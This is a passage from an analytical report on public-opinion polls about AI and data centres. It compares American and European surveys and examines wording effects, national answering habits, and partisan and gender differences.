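| Neighbours' quality of life | 30 | 49 | 19 |
| The environment | 39 | 54 | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 21 | 9 |

In January, a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centres, and more people thought they were good for local jobs than thought they were bad. Those who had heard a lot were the most negative. Two-thirds of them said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little.

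On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

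The votes show that the opposition found in polls can decide elections. They are a poor guide to how common that opposition is nationally, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote when a developer has proposed a project there or residents have already organised against one.

### Why the gap with Europe depends on the question

In the Mandate survey, 63 per cent of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news. That was 31 to 42 points more than in the European countries, by the range Dessewffy gives in Social Europe. Public First found a much smaller difference. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*, 26 per cent of Americans wanted more AI data centres built, compared with about 30 per cent of Britons, Germans and French people. TechInformed puts the European figure at roughly a third. The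 gap is therefore 4 to 7 points, and with 1,200 interviews per country, a 4-point gap is barely more than chance could produce.

One reason is that Mandate's figure measures opposition and Public First's measures support. Suppose that in country A 26 per cent of people want more data centres, 60 per cent do not and 14 per cent have no view, while in country B the figures are 30, 30 and 40. The countries differ by 4 points in support and 30 in opposition, so both polls' findings could be true of the same two countries. Many continental Europeans are undecided about AI in general, so many may well be undecided about data centres too.

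People are also less favourable to data centres when asked about their own area. Conjointly, a market research company, asked the same people about new data centres in their country and in their local area. Support fell from 25 per cent nationally to 21 per cent locally in the United States, and from 27 to 20 per cent in Australia. These falls are small partly because support was already low, and opposition can change more. In a YouGov poll for the consultancy Cavendish, 13 per cent of the youngest British adults opposed data centres nationally and 31 per cent opposed one in their own area, according to Peck's *Gen Z don’t want data centres in their backyard*.

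Counting opponents instead of supporters probably explains more of the discrepancy than the local wording does. The local wording would widen the gap between countries only if it put off Americans more than Europeans. That is plausible, because many Americans have seen protests or a proposal in their own county, while a European may be picturing a data centre for the first time. But ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and still more opposed one in their own community.

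Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the strength of American opposition "uniquely American" and attributes much of it to Democrats. Americans support data centres at about the same rate as the British, French and Germans, so that description depends on how many people in each country actively oppose them.

### Opposition in Europe

British opinion is weak evidence that Europeans are calmer than Americans about data centres. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 53 per cent of Britons said they would oppose one in their local area and 16 per cent said they would support it. Of those who took a side, 77 per cent were opposed, close to the 81 per cent that Annenberg found among Americans in the summer.

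Dessewffy does not say whether his range for "European countries", roughly 21 to 32 per cent, includes Britain. If it does, Ipsos found far more opposition than Mandate did, perhaps because British opinion hardened in the autumn or because some people who would oppose a data centre do not think of it as bad news. If the range excludes Britain, Britons could resemble Americans on data centres as well as on harm from AI, which would fit Dessewffy's argument.

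British results also vary with the sponsor and the wording. Peck reports that 69 per cent of Britons in the Cavendish poll supported data centres, more than twice the share who wanted more of them in Public First's survey. Compare the Cloud's *89% of UK adults know little about data centres* reports another British poll, in which support for building new ones rose from 54 to 73 per cent after respondents read a short factual description. Descriptions that seem neutral to a pollster may still omit the effect on electricity bills.

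In October 2025 the polling company Savanta surveyed 5,032 people in Germany, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and Britain about data centres for a group of environmental and digital-rights organisations. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025) reports that 69 per cent were concerned about data centres' effect on their own water supply and 83 per cent thought the centres should pay more than households towards the electricity grid. Only 4 per cent would put data centres first in an energy shortage.

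The poll suggests that Europeans share the worries behind much of the American opposition to data centres, and that opposition could grow in Europe if more developers sought sites there. It doesn't show that Europeans oppose data centres, because questions about water and household bills invite concern, and few people would put a data centre ahead of a hospital whatever they thought of AI.

### Whether data centres turn people against AI

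Dessewffy's explanation holds only if data centres make people think worse of AI. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, argues instead that opposition to data centres reflects growing concern about AI in general, and not only worry about water and energy.

Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than others. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but by a much smaller margin, so general negativity cannot explain the whole difference. The finding is consistent with people opposing data centres because they dislike AI, or disliking AI because of what they have heard about data centres.

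Comparing responses to buildings with different purposes gives better evidence. When the August survey described data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 per cent of Americans supported building more of them in the country and 24 per cent were opposed. For data centres that train AI models, 31 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent opposed. Opposition was therefore 9 points higher when the purpose was AI. Some of that difference could still reflect concern about resources, if people assume that AI needs larger buildings and more power. But an office for a new AI laboratory, which needs little water, also had a lower net score (+5) than data centres for government records (+11).

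Researchers at the University of Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills in a randomised experiment. The UVA National Security Institute's summary, *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), concludes that people judge the other facilities on their merits but use the question about data centres to judge the AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government mattered more than proximity. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, says people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

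The experiment can show that people react more harshly to a data centre than to a landfill, because the researchers randomly assigned which one each person considered. They could not randomly assign distrust of technology companies, so the claim about motives rests on correlations, like Public First's.

Few opponents can be reacting to a data centre near their home, since Milltown found that only 8 per cent of them knew of one. Axios reports that an April analysis by Pew found that living near an existing or planned data centre made little difference to people's views. If data centres do make Americans more hostile to AI, it must be mainly through news coverage, politics or fears about bills, rather than noise from a nearby site.

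When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources, about a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Concerns about AI made up most of the rest. People don't always know or state their real motives, and water may be a more respectable objection than a dislike of technology companies.

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. They seem to object more to local costs than to AI. However, 22 per cent would accept only payments above $1 million, and a person who dislikes AI might still take $10,000.

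Annenberg's figures are the hardest to fit with Wride's view. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years did not change significantly, going from 42 to 39 per cent. Growing dislike of AI can hardly have caused that rise. Heavy users of AI were also almost as opposed to a local data centre as people who had not used it in the past month, at 60 and 64 per cent, although only 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of non-users. Age may hide some of the connection between opinion of AI and opposition to data centres. Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, and if they also use AI more, they would raise the figure for heavy users.

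The same figures also count against Dessewffy's argument. Americans in the Mandate survey were 31 to 42 points more likely than Europeans to call a local data centre bad news. For that to produce the whole 15-point gap in perceived harm, holding this opinion would have to make people 36 to 48 points more likely to say that AI is harmful. An effect that large should have been visible in Annenberg's surveys. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points there, which would have raised the share of the public with a negative view of AI by 4 to 6 points. If the spring sample was about as large as the summer one, the true change in that share was probably between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 2.

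A smaller or slower effect is still possible. Four months may be too short for anger about a data centre to change people's views of AI, and Annenberg asked about the next ten years, not present harm. But data centres probably drew wide attention too late to cause most American unease about AI. In January 2026, more than two years after Pew recorded its jump in concern, only a quarter of Americans had heard a lot about data centres.

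Ireland is a rough test of Dessewffy's explanation within Europe. Data centres use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, according to its Central Statistics Office, and the Irish were as nervous about AI as Americans in the 2025 Ipsos survey, which fits the explanation. But New Zealanders were about as nervous in 2024, and data centres are far less concentrated there than in Ireland.

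## Why the surveys give different answers

Five international surveys besides Mandate's compare Americans with continental Europeans. The table gives the percentage who chose the negative answer to one main question from each survey.

| Survey | Interviews | Respondents | Negative answer | United States | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | Opt-in panels, online | AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits | 36 | 14 to 27 |
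| Ipsos | 2025 | Online | AI products and services make me nervous | 64 | 40 to 55 |
| Pew Research Center | January to June 2025 | Random samples, by telephone in Europe and mostly online in the United States | More concerned than excited | 50 | 29 to 50 |
| Gallup | April to July 2026 | Normally random samples, by telephone or face to face | AI makes me feel worried | 74 | 67 at most |
| Public First | Published June 2026 | Probably online | AI will make society worse | 40 | – |
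| Mandate | Before August 2026 | Probably online | AI's effects on society are already negative | 50 | 35 on average |

The dash marks results that GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* gives only as a ranking, in which the French and the Germans are less pessimistic than the Americans.

Between 36 and 74 per cent of Americans count as negative about AI, depending on the survey. That 38-point spread is more than twice the gap Mandate found between the United States and continental Europe. The direction of the gap varies much less from survey to survey. In the other five surveys, no continental public gave more negative answers to these questions than Americans did, although Italians matched them in Pew's.

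Mandate's figures are also 14 or 15 points higher than YouGov's for Americans, Britons and the continental average. A harsher question or a year of bad news could raise every country's figure by that much without changing the gaps between countries.

### How wording moves the American figure

In May 2026, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 39 per cent chose more harm, 9 per cent more good, and 52 per cent equal amounts. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone without offering a middle answer. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34 per cent thought it would do more good, and 11 per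 cent gave no opinion.

If the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls reached people with the same opinions and differed only in the answers they offered, the 52 per cent in Gallup's middle group would split without the middle answer into 16 points for "more harm", 25 for "more good" and 11 for no opinion. The people in the middle would then lean towards AI by about three to two. The real lean may be smaller, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about society, and Public First found Americans more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on society.

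Roser compared these two polls with three others from 2026, by Pew, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. All five found more negative than positive views. The next table covers four of them. The Annenberg row shows an earlier survey than the one Roser used, and its figures come from The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The last row shows an opt-in poll, the American part of the nine-country survey in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

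| Poll | Negative | Middle | Positive | No opinion | Negative, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 1 | 85 |
| Gallup and Bentley, May 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 0 | 81 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 42 | 32 | 17 | 9 | 71 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55 | – | 34 | 11 | 62 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 36 | 20 | 25 | 19 | 59 |

The last column ranges from 59 to 85 per cent and is highest in the two polls where most people chose the middle answer. It would hardly vary if that answer drew equally from both sides, so Americans who mildly favour AI seem more likely to call themselves undecided than those who mildly dislike it. Leaving out the undecided is therefore an imperfect way to compare countries, because a popular middle answer can make the remaining people look more hostile to AI than the public as a whole.

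Answers also depend on which area of life the question covers. In Quinnipiac's survey, 64 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, compared with 45 per cent in health care. People asked about "society" have to decide whether to think of schools or hospitals.

Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement separately. Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent were both. Three months later, Pew, which asks people which feeling is stronger, found 52 per cent mainly concerned. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the share of Americans who are concerned about AI.

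The contrast is even larger for questions about extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, cited by Roser, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A year earlier, YouGov gave people in nine countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick the three most likely. Only 9 to 16 per cent in each country included robots or AI. Public alarm may have grown between the polls, but most of the difference must come from asking about one danger instead of making people choose among several.

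### What the other polls imply about Mandate's 50 per cent

If Mandate offered an answer like "equal amounts", its American figure is surprisingly high. It is 11 points above Gallup's 39 per cent, and with samples of about 1,556 and 3,270 people, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 3 points. Annenberg's figure of 42 per cent is also lower than Mandate's, although it concerns the next ten years. If Mandate did offer such an answer, its American respondents were more negative than a random sample would have been, or its question drew more negative answers.

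If Mandate offered no middle answer, its figure of 50 per cent is unremarkable. It is 5 points below Quinnipiac's, a gap only a little larger than chance could explain given Quinnipiac's reported margin of error of 3.3 points.

Dessewffy's article in Social Europe mentions neutral answers about AI's merits, which suggests a third possibility, that the question offered "neutral" as its middle answer. A person who sees both harm and good in AI might choose "equal amounts" if it were offered, but may pick a side if the only middle answer is "neutral", because that seems to describe someone with no opinion. Such a question would probably produce a result between Gallup's and Quinnipiac's.

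Pew's 52 per cent is close to Mandate's 50 but supports it only weakly, because Pew did not ask about harm already done. The Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post is better evidence, because its question was closer to Mandate's. In October 2026, Ipsos asked a random sample of 2,545 Americans whether AI was a good or bad thing for society, and most said bad. According to Roser, 17 per cent called it "extremely bad" and 2 per cent "extremely good".

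A survey's date affects judgements of harm more than feelings. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in the Gallup and Bentley poll and from 44 to 55 per cent in Quinnipiac's, while Pew's concerned share rose by 2 points. Gallup's figure had been 40 per cent in 2023, so it was low in 2025 and returned to about its earlier level in 2026. YouGov's figure for Americans was 36 per cent in August 2025. A rise of 8 to 11 points would have taken it to between 44 and 47 per cent a year later, closing most of the gap with Mandate's figure.

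Continental Europe has no equally long survey series, and Mandate's figure there is also 14 points above YouGov's. Either Europeans became more negative about AI by about as much as Americans did in that year, or Mandate's wording explains more of the difference in continental Europe than in the United States.

### The Italian discrepancy

Italians are among the most worried Europeans in one survey and among the most favourable in others:

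| Survey | Result for Italy |
|---|---|
| Pew, early 2025, telephone | 50 per cent mainly concerned, 12 per cent mainly excited |
| Ipsos, 2025, online | 44 per cent nervous, 49 per cent excited |
| YouGov, August 2025, online | Net score of +6 for AI's effect on job security |
| Mandate, 2026, probably online | 45 per cent neutral or unsure about AI's merits |

Pew and YouGov may have got different answers because Pew asked about a feeling and YouGov about a judgement. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think of something differs from how they feel about it. An Italian might find AI unsettling and still judge that it has been good for workers so far. That would explain the difference between Pew and YouGov, but not between Pew and Ipsos, which also asked about feelings and found slightly more excitement than nervousness.

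The Pew and Ipsos results are hard to reconcile. Pew measured the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI, and Ipsos measured the share who say AI makes them nervous. People in the first group would presumably also belong to the second, so the Ipsos share should be larger. It was larger in 11 of the 12 Western countries that both firms surveyed in 2025, by an average of 17 points, but in Italy it was 6 points smaller. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, while Pew asked about AI in daily life, but they did so in all 12 countries, so this difference alone doesn't explain the Italian result.

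Telephone interviews reach people who are seldom online and whom an internet panel misses. Suppose these people make up 15 per cent of Italian adults and all of them told Pew they were mainly concerned. For the total to reach 50 per cent, 41 per cent of the remaining adults would still have to be mainly concerned. That is 12 points above the figure for the whole German sample, so missing the offline population cannot fully explain the difference.

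Members of online panels could also differ from other Italians who use the internet. They may be keener on technology, and this difference may be larger in Italy than in Germany. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including Italy, which found opinion on generative AI and job security almost evenly split. This fits YouGov's score of +6, but it is not an independent check because YouGov also collected the data for this survey.

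Differences in timing explain very little of the disagreement. Pew finished its European interviews in April 2025 and YouGov polled in August, so if timing explained the gap between them, Italian opinion of AI would have had to improve enormously in four months. Mandate's survey came at least a year after Pew's, which left more time for opinion to change.

Translation is a more plausible explanation. The nearest Italian word to "excited" is *eccitato*, which often suggests agitation or sexual arousal, so a translator might choose *entusiasta* instead. If so, fewer people would call themselves more enthusiastic than concerned, and the concerned share would rise. But translators face the same difficulty in Spanish, and only 39 per cent of Spaniards were mainly concerned.

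The most likely explanation is that several of these causes worked in the same direction. A pollster could investigate by asking an Italian online panel Pew's question and asking Italians Ipsos's question by telephone. The samples would explain the difference if the answers varied with the interview method, and the wording would explain it if they varied with the question.

In the Mandate survey, 55 per cent of Italians took a side and the rest were neutral. About 45 per cent of all Italians were negative if those who took a side split as Pew's respondents did, and about 26 per cent if they split as YouGov's did when it asked about AI's effect on society. Mandate's neutral share does not show which estimate is right, but choosing one over the other moves an equally weighted continental average by less than 3 points, because Italy is one of seven countries.

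### National answering habits

Whatever the subject, some people avoid the ends of a scale and others avoid the middle. Some tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. Survey researchers call these habits response styles and have often found that they differ between countries. Japanese and Chinese respondents tend to use the middle of a scale more than Americans do, and southern Europeans tend to use the ends more than northern Europeans do.

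Such habits can make survey results differ between countries even when opinions are the same. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are strongly negative about AI, 250 mildly negative, 200 neutral, 250 mildly positive and 100 strongly positive. Everyone with a strong opinion states it. Of those with a mild opinion, 80 per cent state it in country A and 40 per cent in country B, and the rest choose the middle answer.

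A pollster would count 400 negative answers in A (200 strong and 200 mild) and 300 in B (200 strong and 100 mild). The 10-percentage-point gap would come entirely from people's answering habits. The same habits could also hide a real difference. If B had 250 strongly negative and 375 mildly negative people, the pollster would count 250 negative answers from the first group and 150 from the second, or 400 in total. The two countries would appear identical, although 625 people in B disliked AI and only 450 in A did.

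Pew's European results show signs of such a habit. Italians, Spaniards and Greeks chose the middle answer less often than Swedes, the Dutch and Germans. If Italians had chosen it as often as Germans did, and the remaining Italians had split between the other answers in the same proportions as before, 37 per cent would have been mainly concerned, not 50. Answering habits could therefore account for up to 13 points of the 21-point gap between Italy and Germany.

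The Mandate survey casts doubt on the idea that Italians have a lasting dislike of middle answers. That dislike should make Italy's neutral or unsure share smaller than Germany's, but the survey found it slightly larger (45 per cent against 41 per cent). Perhaps many Italians are unsure about AI without feeling torn between concern and excitement, in which case the two middle answers attract different people.

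A tendency to agree with statements is easier to check, because Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with one unfavourable statement and one favourable one. People with that tendency would score high on both. In 2025, the English-speaking countries scored 16 points higher than the seven continental ones on nervousness but 8 points lower on excitement. Subtracting excitement from nervousness removes any tendency that affects both answers equally, and it widens the gap to 24 points. A habit of agreeing therefore does not explain the English-speaking countries' greater nervousness.

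The tendency to answer "neutral" did not vary much in YouGov's poll, where the nine countries' neutral shares differed by at most 7 points. If continental Europeans in Mandate's survey had chosen "neutral" 7 points more often than Americans, and all of those extra answers had replaced negative ones, that tendency would explain less than half of the 15-point gap. This is only a rough guide, because Mandate's question may have led more people to choose the middle answer than YouGov's did.

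### Testing whether a question means the same thing

Researchers can check a questionnaire before using it. Two translators may work separately and then reconcile their versions, or a third person may translate the result back into English to expose mistakes. In cognitive interviews, people explain how they understood a question and arrived at their answer.

A statistical test becomes possible once the survey is complete, provided that it contains several questions about the same opinion. The usual model treats each answer as a result of that underlying opinion:

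answer = τ + λ × opinion + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to the opinion, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose opinion is zero on the scale. Researchers estimate both for every question in every country. They check first that the same questions group together in every country, then that each question's λ is the same across countries, and then that its τ is too. If the λs match, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether worry about AI rises with age in both Italy and Germany. To compare national averages, they also need the τs to match.

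Suppose people rate their nervousness about AI from 1 to 5, and τ is 3.0 for the English question but 2.6 for the Italian one because the Italian word is stronger. The ratings of an American and an Italian with the same opinion would differ by 0.4 on average. If the survey included other, well-translated questions, this one would stand out, and the analyst could drop it or adjust for the difference.

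The test cannot detect a habit that shifts every answer by the same amount. If Italians answered every question 0.4 points lower out of habit, no single question would stand out and the result would look like a real difference in opinion. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements helps, because a habit of agreeing makes people seem more positive on the first kind and more negative on the second. The test also needs at least three or four questions about one opinion, so a pollster who asks only whether AI's effects are negative cannot use it.

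Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations, can reveal differences in how people use the answer options. An interviewer might describe a town where AI has shortened the wait for cancer tests and put a tenth of office workers out of work, then ask whether its effect there is positive, neutral or negative. If Americans mostly say "negative" and Germans mostly say "neutral" about the same town, the two publics draw the line in different places, and the analyst can adjust their answers about their own countries. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the adjustment.

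In a poll like Mandate's, the pollster could run a simpler experiment by giving a random half of respondents in each country a question with a middle answer and the other half the same question without one. If removing the middle answer raised the share of negative answers by 10 points in the United States and by 20 in Germany, part of the original gap between the two countries would come from the answer choices.

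None of the six pollsters appears to have published a statistical test of comparability for its AI questions. Dreksler and colleagues found that research on AI opinion in general uses validated measures too rarely. Psychologists have built several multi-question scales of attitudes to AI, and some have compared versions in different languages, but mostly with volunteers rather than national samples.

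Among the pollsters, Gallup has come closest to testing whether survey wording means the same thing across languages, through the cognitive interviews that Lau and Nugroho describe. But Gallup held these interviews in four countries, of which only Britain was European, so they could not show whether the Dutch and Italian words for "worried" are as strong as the English one. As the results come in, Gallup plans to examine whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers across countries.

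The International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions, provides better data for such a test. Bautista and colleagues have so far published only an initial analysis of its 2024 data. They found that people's views depended on how AI was used. About six in ten worried that AI would take over many human jobs, while about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. Answers that vary so much by use may not reflect a single underlying opinion of AI, which the statistical test needs in order to make a comparison. The data are open to other researchers, who could check whether they do.

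## Who sees harm within each country

Translation and national answering habits matter less in comparisons within a single country, where nearly everyone answers the same question in the same language. Within countries, Dessewffy compares voters of different politics, and men with women. He concludes from the political comparison that geography matters more than ideology.

### How much of the gap left-wing voters could explain

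Writing in Social Europe, Dessewffy reports that most progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, with majorities of up to 57 per cent. He says positive and neutral answers dominate among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. He gives no percentages for these countries, and his description could still hold if 40 per cent of those voters were negative. He does not mention left-wing voters in Germany, France or Italy.

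He also does not say what share of Americans he counts as progressive, so estimating their effect on the national figure requires assuming one. If 40 per cent of Americans are progressive and 57 per cent of progressives see harm, progressives contribute 0.40 × 57, or 22.8 points, to the national figure of 50. The other 60 per cent of Americans contribute the remaining 27.2 points, so about 45 per cent of them (27.2 / 0.60) must see harm. That is still ten points above the continental average of 35.

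The result does not depend much on the assumed share:

| Assumed share of progressives | Other Americans who see harm | Points above continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 13 |
| 40% | 45% | 10 |
| 50% | 43% | 8 |
| 68% | 35% | 0 |

If progressives are 40 per cent of Americans, their greater hostility to AI explains about a third of the 15-point gap between the United States and Europe. They would have to be about two-thirds of the population to explain all of it.

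Dessewffy is therefore right that the gap is not just a matter of left-wing opinion. But the article's summary, "geography beats ideology", is too strong, because the differences by ideology and geography are about the same size. With a 40 per cent share, progressives are about 12 points more negative than other Americans, who are 10 points more negative than continental Europeans.

The 57 per cent may also be the figure for British progressives. If 40 per cent of Britons are progressive and 57 per cent of those see harm, then about 39 per cent of other Britons do, only 4 points more than on the continent. Ideology would then explain most of Britain's 11-point gap. The share of American progressives who see harm could be as low as 51 per cent, almost the same as for other Americans.

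### Democrats and Republicans

Several polls find little difference between Democrats and Republicans in their concern about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted online in October 2025. Almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans chose one of the two highest of five ratings for how risky AI would be for society. Pew Research Center also found the parties nearly even when it asked about concern and excitement. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, likewise reports no large party divide.

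The parties were further apart when Fox News (2026) asked voters in April whether they had a favourable view of AI. Fifty-three per cent of Republicans did, so at most 47 per cent had an unfavourable view.

| Poll | Negative answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI will be risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
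| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| EPIC, 2025 | AI will hurt the economy more than help it | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Unfavourable view of AI | 61 | 47 at most | 14 at least |

The 5-point difference in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey could be due to chance, given the size of its sample. But Annenberg also asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, seven in the spring and six in the summer, and Democrats were more negative than Republicans about every one, by an average of 11 points. The difference was largest on the environment, where 58 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expected harm, and smallest on medical research, at 17 and 13 per cent. On jobs, the figures were 66 and 50 per cent. A single question about AI in general may therefore understate how far apart the parties are.

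Until recently, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, by about 15 points in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025 the two parties were level, although the national total had barely changed. If the parties are about equal in size, concern must have fallen from roughly 60 to 50 per cent among Republicans and risen from roughly 45 to 51 per cent among Democrats.

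Left-wing hostility to AI cannot have created the difference between Americans and Europeans. When Ipsos found English-speaking countries 16 points more nervous than continental ones in late 2021, the more worried Americans were on the right. Democrats' growing worry since then may have helped maintain the gap, but Republicans' declining worry would have tended to narrow it.

### AI, data centres or technology companies

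Public First's remark that Democrats do much to set America apart is about data centres, not AI itself. In its international survey, about 37 per cent of Donald Trump's voters wanted more data centres built, compared with about 30 per cent of people in Britain, Germany and France and fewer than 25 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Democrats cannot be the whole explanation, however. Suppose that Trump voters, Harris voters and everyone else each make up a third of American adults, and that 20 to 24 per cent of Harris voters wanted more data centres. For the national figure to be 26 per cent, only 17 to 21 per cent of people who voted for neither candidate can have wanted more. They would have lowered the national figure at least about as much as Harris voters did.

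The parties also differ more clearly on local data centres than on AI's overall effect. Annenberg found that 69 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans opposed one in their area. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a July poll by POLITICO and Public First in which 53 per cent of Harris voters and 33 per cent of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home.

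Part of this difference has nothing to do with AI. ITIF gives party results for the August survey in which Public First described data centres with different purposes. The figures are net scores among people planning to vote for each party:

| Purpose of the data centre | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, video and photo storage | +14 | +35 | 21 |
| Training AI models | −12 | +22 | 34 |

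Democrats and Republicans were 21 points apart on data centres for banking and video. The gap was 13 points wider for data centres used for AI, because that use put off Democrats twice as much as it did Republicans.

Attitudes to technology companies have also divided along party lines. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also scored better among Republicans. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. According to Axios (2026), Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Americans may judge AI companies partly by their relations with the president, although one company is weak evidence for that.

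Recent changes in Republicans' views of AI are mixed. According to the same Axios report, 44 per cent of Republicans had become more positive about it in the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats. But Gallup found that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026, which was still the highest of any group.

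### Left and right in Europe

European results by party mostly cover AI use rather than views of its harms. English and colleagues found that supporters of Vox in Spain, Fratelli d'Italia in Italy and Marine Le Pen in France were more likely than other voters to never use AI. In Germany, the share who never use it was lowest among supporters of the centre-left Greens. In Britain, supporters of the Conservatives and Reform UK were no more or less likely than others to use AI weekly, once the analysis allowed for age, education and work.

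Avoidance on the continent is therefore, if anything, more common on the right. That fits only loosely with Dessewffy's claim that left-wing hostility to AI did not originate in Europe. Age may also explain some of the pattern, since English and colleagues point out that German Green voters tend to be young.

Evidence on opinions is scarcer. In two telephone surveys of Hungarians in 2023, views of AI varied little between political groups but clearly varied with gender, income and knowledge of AI. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, describes British opinion as broadly consistent across demographic groups, though this does not rule out a difference between parties.

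One experiment suggests that the "culture war" over AI that Dessewffy warns against would be hard to start. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned them to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement.

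People's views moved closer together after they read the statements. Those who were initially positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who were initially negative responded more to the optimistic one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. The results were similar in all three countries, so Americans were apparently no easier to polarise than Germans or Italians.

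The experiment is limited because it used a fictitious politician, who has no followers. A real party leader may persuade supporters to adopt a position simply by holding it. American opinion of technology companies has also become more partisan since 2024.

### Women and men

Dessewffy does not say how much more positive men were than women in Mandate's nine countries. He suggests that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), non-consensual pornography and AI-assisted harassment may partly explain the difference. Women are the main victims of all three.

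If this were the main reason, the gender gap should be wider on questions about society than on those about the economy. English and colleagues found the reverse. In the Netherlands, 42 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women expected AI to help the economy, a gap of 20 points, compared with 14 points on society. In Poland, the gap was 15 points on the economy and 7 on society.

American surveys show a similar pattern. Eom and colleagues found that 51 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men rated AI as risky for society. The gap was wider on whether industry should fund AI research, which 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women favoured. In a poll by the Rainey Center, an American policy group, 39 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women had a favourable view of data centres. That 19-point gap was wider than the 11-point gap between Republicans and Democrats, and fear of deepfakes is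 unlikely to explain it.

Deepfakes could still have added to the gap by the time of the Mandate survey. The YouGov surveys ended in December 2025, before the scandal over sexualised images of women made with Grok, the chatbot on X, peaked in January 2026.

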